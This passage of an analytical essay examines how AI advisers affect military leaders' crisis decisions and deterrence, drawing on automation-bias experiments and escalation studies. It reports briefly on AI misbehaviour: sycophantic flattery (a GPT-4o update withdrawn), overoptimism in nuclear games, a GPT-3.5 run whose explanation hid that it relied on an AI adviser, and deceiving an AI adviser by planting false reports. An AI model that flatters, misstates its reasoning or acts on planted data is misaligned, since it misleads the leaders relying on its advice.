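People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate is far lower than in the drone mission, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. An adviser that is right or wrong at random will agree about half the time, so if people seldom changed an answer the adviser had supported, they gave way in a little under half of the disagreements. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right.

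Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. Their statistical model supports this. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. However, very few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

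Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft for themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only rounds where the advice was wrong, the statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group. Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

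This part of the study is weak evidence of distrust. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust. But the number of rounds counted suggests that this figure includes people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real AI targeting aid. The personnel tended to resist its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this resistance and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

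Participants in a field study of military ethics, *Robots in the moral loop*, were also sceptical. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none mentioned following the robot blindly. People don't always know what influenced them, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a count of changed decisions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to strategic decisions than most of these participants. Their trust in AI for such decisions depended on a combination of its technical features, how the military would use it and how people would oversee it. The survey measured the officers' attitudes, not how they would respond to an alarming forecast.

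People seem most likely to follow a machine's advice when they can't check it and haven't seen the machine fail, and least likely when following it means killing civilians. A leader deciding whether a rival is bluffing faces both conditions. She can't check the advice against what the rival actually intends, but she knows that people will die if she gets it wrong.

### How advice changes the leader's choice

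In the running example, a leader holds back if she puts the chance of punishment above 8%. Suppose she averages her own estimate with an AI's, giving the AI's more weight the more she trusts it.

| Weight on the AI's estimate | Leader's own estimate 12%, AI's 3% | Leader's own estimate 4%, AI's 16% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12%: holds back | 4%: acts |
| A quarter | 10%: holds back | 7%: acts |
| Half | 7.5%: acts | 10%: holds back |
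| Three quarters | 5%: acts | 13%: holds back |

Automation bias therefore doesn't in itself make a leader easier or harder to deter. If the AI rates a threat as more serious than she does, trusting it makes her more cautious. For example, an AI might detect fuel trucks at a rival's missile bases and warn a president who had decided that the rival would never attack. If the AI rates the threat as less serious than she does, the same trust would make her less cautious.

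A leader's decision can also depend on whether the estimate is a range or a single number. People dislike unknown odds, so a leader might hold back if a report put the chance of retaliation between zero and 15%, but feel reassured if it gave a figure of 3.2% based on the same poor evidence.

The AI's estimate may also be biased. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. An adviser with this bias might treat a Russian warning as preparation for an attack, or a Russian promise as worthless. Officials can look for such problems by asking the same question in different ways, for instance in the two languages that led to different choices in Touchent's game. If the answers were opposite, the leader would know not to rely on either.

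An AI adviser can affect how fully a leader sees the consequences of an action. If she is considering closing a strait, it could show her which hospitals would run short of medicine and which allies would lose their fuel. But a list of quantified consequences can make her overlook those without a number. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models (2025)* notes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to understand the non-material consequences of war and to see the situation from their opponents' perspective. An estimate that includes destroyed ships but not the anger of a humiliated enemy will understate the harm.

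Leaders are most likely to want encouragement about what they stand to gain. An adviser with no career to protect could have challenged the Argentine rulers' wishful thinking about the Falklands. Officials could also instruct an AI model to make the strongest case against any plan.

However, language models also tend to agree with their users, which developers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. If Argentina's junta had asked such a model how to take the Falklands, but not whether Britain would fight, it might have received an excellent landing plan and no warning about Britain's response. Models can also be overoptimistic even without a user to agree with. Payne compares GPT-5.2's optimism in his nuclear games with human wishful thinking. Sometimes the encouraging advice is correct. If a system like Maven makes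 an attack more likely to succeed, the leader can expect to gain more from attacking and becomes harder to deter.

Fast analysis can give a leader more time to think, unless her armed forces use it to act sooner. When she has little time, she will probably rely more on an AI adviser. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers only about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. But they were answering a simple question, in as little as seven seconds, which is very different from working on a complicated one for a week with little sleep.

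Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see an AI's recommendation. That may help, but having a leader write down her own estimate first can't be enough, because their participants had already committed to an answer and still reversed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. Switching the adviser off in a crisis may be too late to remove its influence. In the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after they lost its help.

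### Someone else to blame

A leader can use a machine's advice as cover for attacking as well as for backing down. Erskine and Miller warn that people who mistake a model's fluent output for reasoned judgement may treat it as responsible for the decision and let leaders "off the moral hook". They also claim that language models don't reason or reflect, which many researchers would dispute. The warning doesn't depend on that claim, because a leader could just as easily blame an adviser that reasoned well.

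Blame affects deterrence when a leader cares more about her own position than about her country's losses. Suppose she counts only a tenth of those losses but would suffer a personal penalty of 40 if an attack brought retaliation. She holds back once the chance of retaliation exceeds about 14%. If the AI's recommendation lets her escape half the blame, the threshold rises to about 21%, so the rival has to make its threat much more believable to deter her.

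Written advice can also restrain a leader. If an AI forecast of a 30% chance of retaliation were on file, she couldn't later claim that nobody had warned her, so she would have more to lose personally by attacking. This works only if the forecast stays on file. If she can rerun the model until she likes the result and keep only that version, she can use it to defend her decision, and no record of the warning remains.

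It would be hard to show afterwards that an AI's advice was bad. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) compares AI advice with codes for secret messages. When a code fails, the enemy can read the messages and act on them, as the United States did in 1943 when it decrypted Admiral Yamamoto's itinerary and shot down his aircraft. But if a government launches a pre-emptive attack because an AI interpreted troop movements as preparation for war, nobody can find out whether the other side would have attacked. The leader can go on defending the decision, and the developers learn little about how to improve the system.

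### Does advice turn into delegation?

Johnson has warned that AI meant to support decisions can gradually come to make them. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) uses the American military theorist John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which a commander repeatedly observes a situation, orients himself, decides and acts. Orienting means making sense of the observations, using experience and culture as well as new information. Boyd thought this step shaped all the others.

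Johnson expects the line between machine prediction and human judgment to blur, though governments usually assume the two can be kept separate. If software selects the reports a president reads, describes the rival's movements as "attack preparations" and offers her three responses, it has already interpreted much of the situation for her. She still chooses, but she may never consider a response that isn't on the list. Johnson also doubts that governments can contain the effects by limiting AI to tactical decisions, because a small incident can have strategic consequences.

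In an article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson gives psychological reasons for the slide. People are slow to trust an algorithm at first, but they trust it more as it proves reliable, sometimes even after there is evidence that it is wrong. They may come to treat it as an authority. They may also put in less effort when they share a task with a machine, as they do when they work in a group, so adding a human to check the software gives less protection than it seems.

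Leo Keay, by contrast, argues in an article for RUSI that refusing to use AI for analysis would also be risky, because leaders would have to rely on a few historical crises and a small number of wargames. He wants humans to keep making the decisions. He imagines many specialised models, with one mapping the steps of escalation, another the adversary's perceptions and another the ways a war might end. Together they could examine millions of scenarios to show leaders where escalation tends to run out of control, rather than to predict what a rival will do. Keay thinks the greatest strategic disasters come less from pure irrationality than from overconfidence in a simple idea of how a war will go.

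His argument is most convincing for peacetime planning, when officials have months to question the results. Johnson is more worried about a commander with a few minutes and one recommendation. A government could accept both arguments by using AI to study escalation in advance but not to give recommendations during a crisis. The studies would still shape how leaders understood the crisis. Keay's specialised models might also agree with one another only because they had the same training or read each other's output. In the undergraduate thesis, the student also gave the crises to GPT-3.5, which launched in nine out of ten runs with the reliable adviser and never without an adviser. In five of those nine runs, its written explanation cited the warning data but not the AI's advice. A leader reading it would have thought that two systems had reached the same conclusion independently.

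The experiments partly support Johnson's warning, but they don't make the outcome look inevitable. Cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, and Israeli personnel resisted advice even though their army had used such systems in war. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after years of good advice.

The formal chain of command matters less to a rival than what the leader does with the AI's advice. If a president accepts 99 recommendations out of 100, the rival is in practice dealing with the AI. The president's readiness to overrule the AI protects her only if she does so mainly when it is wrong. A president who rejected one recommendation in ten at random would be hard to predict and no safer.

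### Threatening a leader and an adviser together

A threat may work on a leader but not on her AI adviser. Suppose an ambassador's grim face and private warning raise a prime minister's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 5% to 20%. Her AI uses only official statements and satellite images, and its estimate rises from 5% to 6%. If she weights the two estimates equally, her combined estimate is 13% and she holds back, but if she gives the AI's estimate nine tenths of the weight, it is 7.4% and she acts.

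The rival should therefore send the threat in a form that both the leader and the software can use. The software needs something it can read or count, such as an exact statement of what would bring retaliation, or missile units leaving their barracks. The leader may need a phone call from someone she knows. The rival's statements and military movements should also be consistent. If its generals are more threatening than its foreign minister, a person might guess which of them speaks for the government, but the software might average the two.

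The promise that goes with a threat is harder to deliver than the threat itself. In 1962, an AI working only from public statements wouldn't have known about Robert Kennedy's private promise on the missiles in Turkey, so it would have told Khrushchev that complying was worth less than it was. If a modern leader received a similar offer, the few people who knew about it might not enter it into a system that hundreds of analysts could read. Müller and colleagues call the people who connect an AI to a government's existing sources and procedures "integrators". Their choices could determine whether a foreign government's offer reaches the AI adviser, and that government will rarely learn what those choices were.

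A rival that doesn't know how much a leader trusts her AI can ask her to restate the threat and the promise in her own words. Her answer would show whether a summary had left one of them out. The rival should also allow enough time for a person to question the AI's advice, even if the software could respond at once.

A state trying to deter a leader who takes advice from AI might be tempted to deceive the AI, for example by filling public sources with false reports of extra missiles. The AI might then advise restraint, or it might conclude that an attack was coming and advise striking first. If the leader's officials discovered the trick, they would have good reason to discount the AI's next warning, which might be true.
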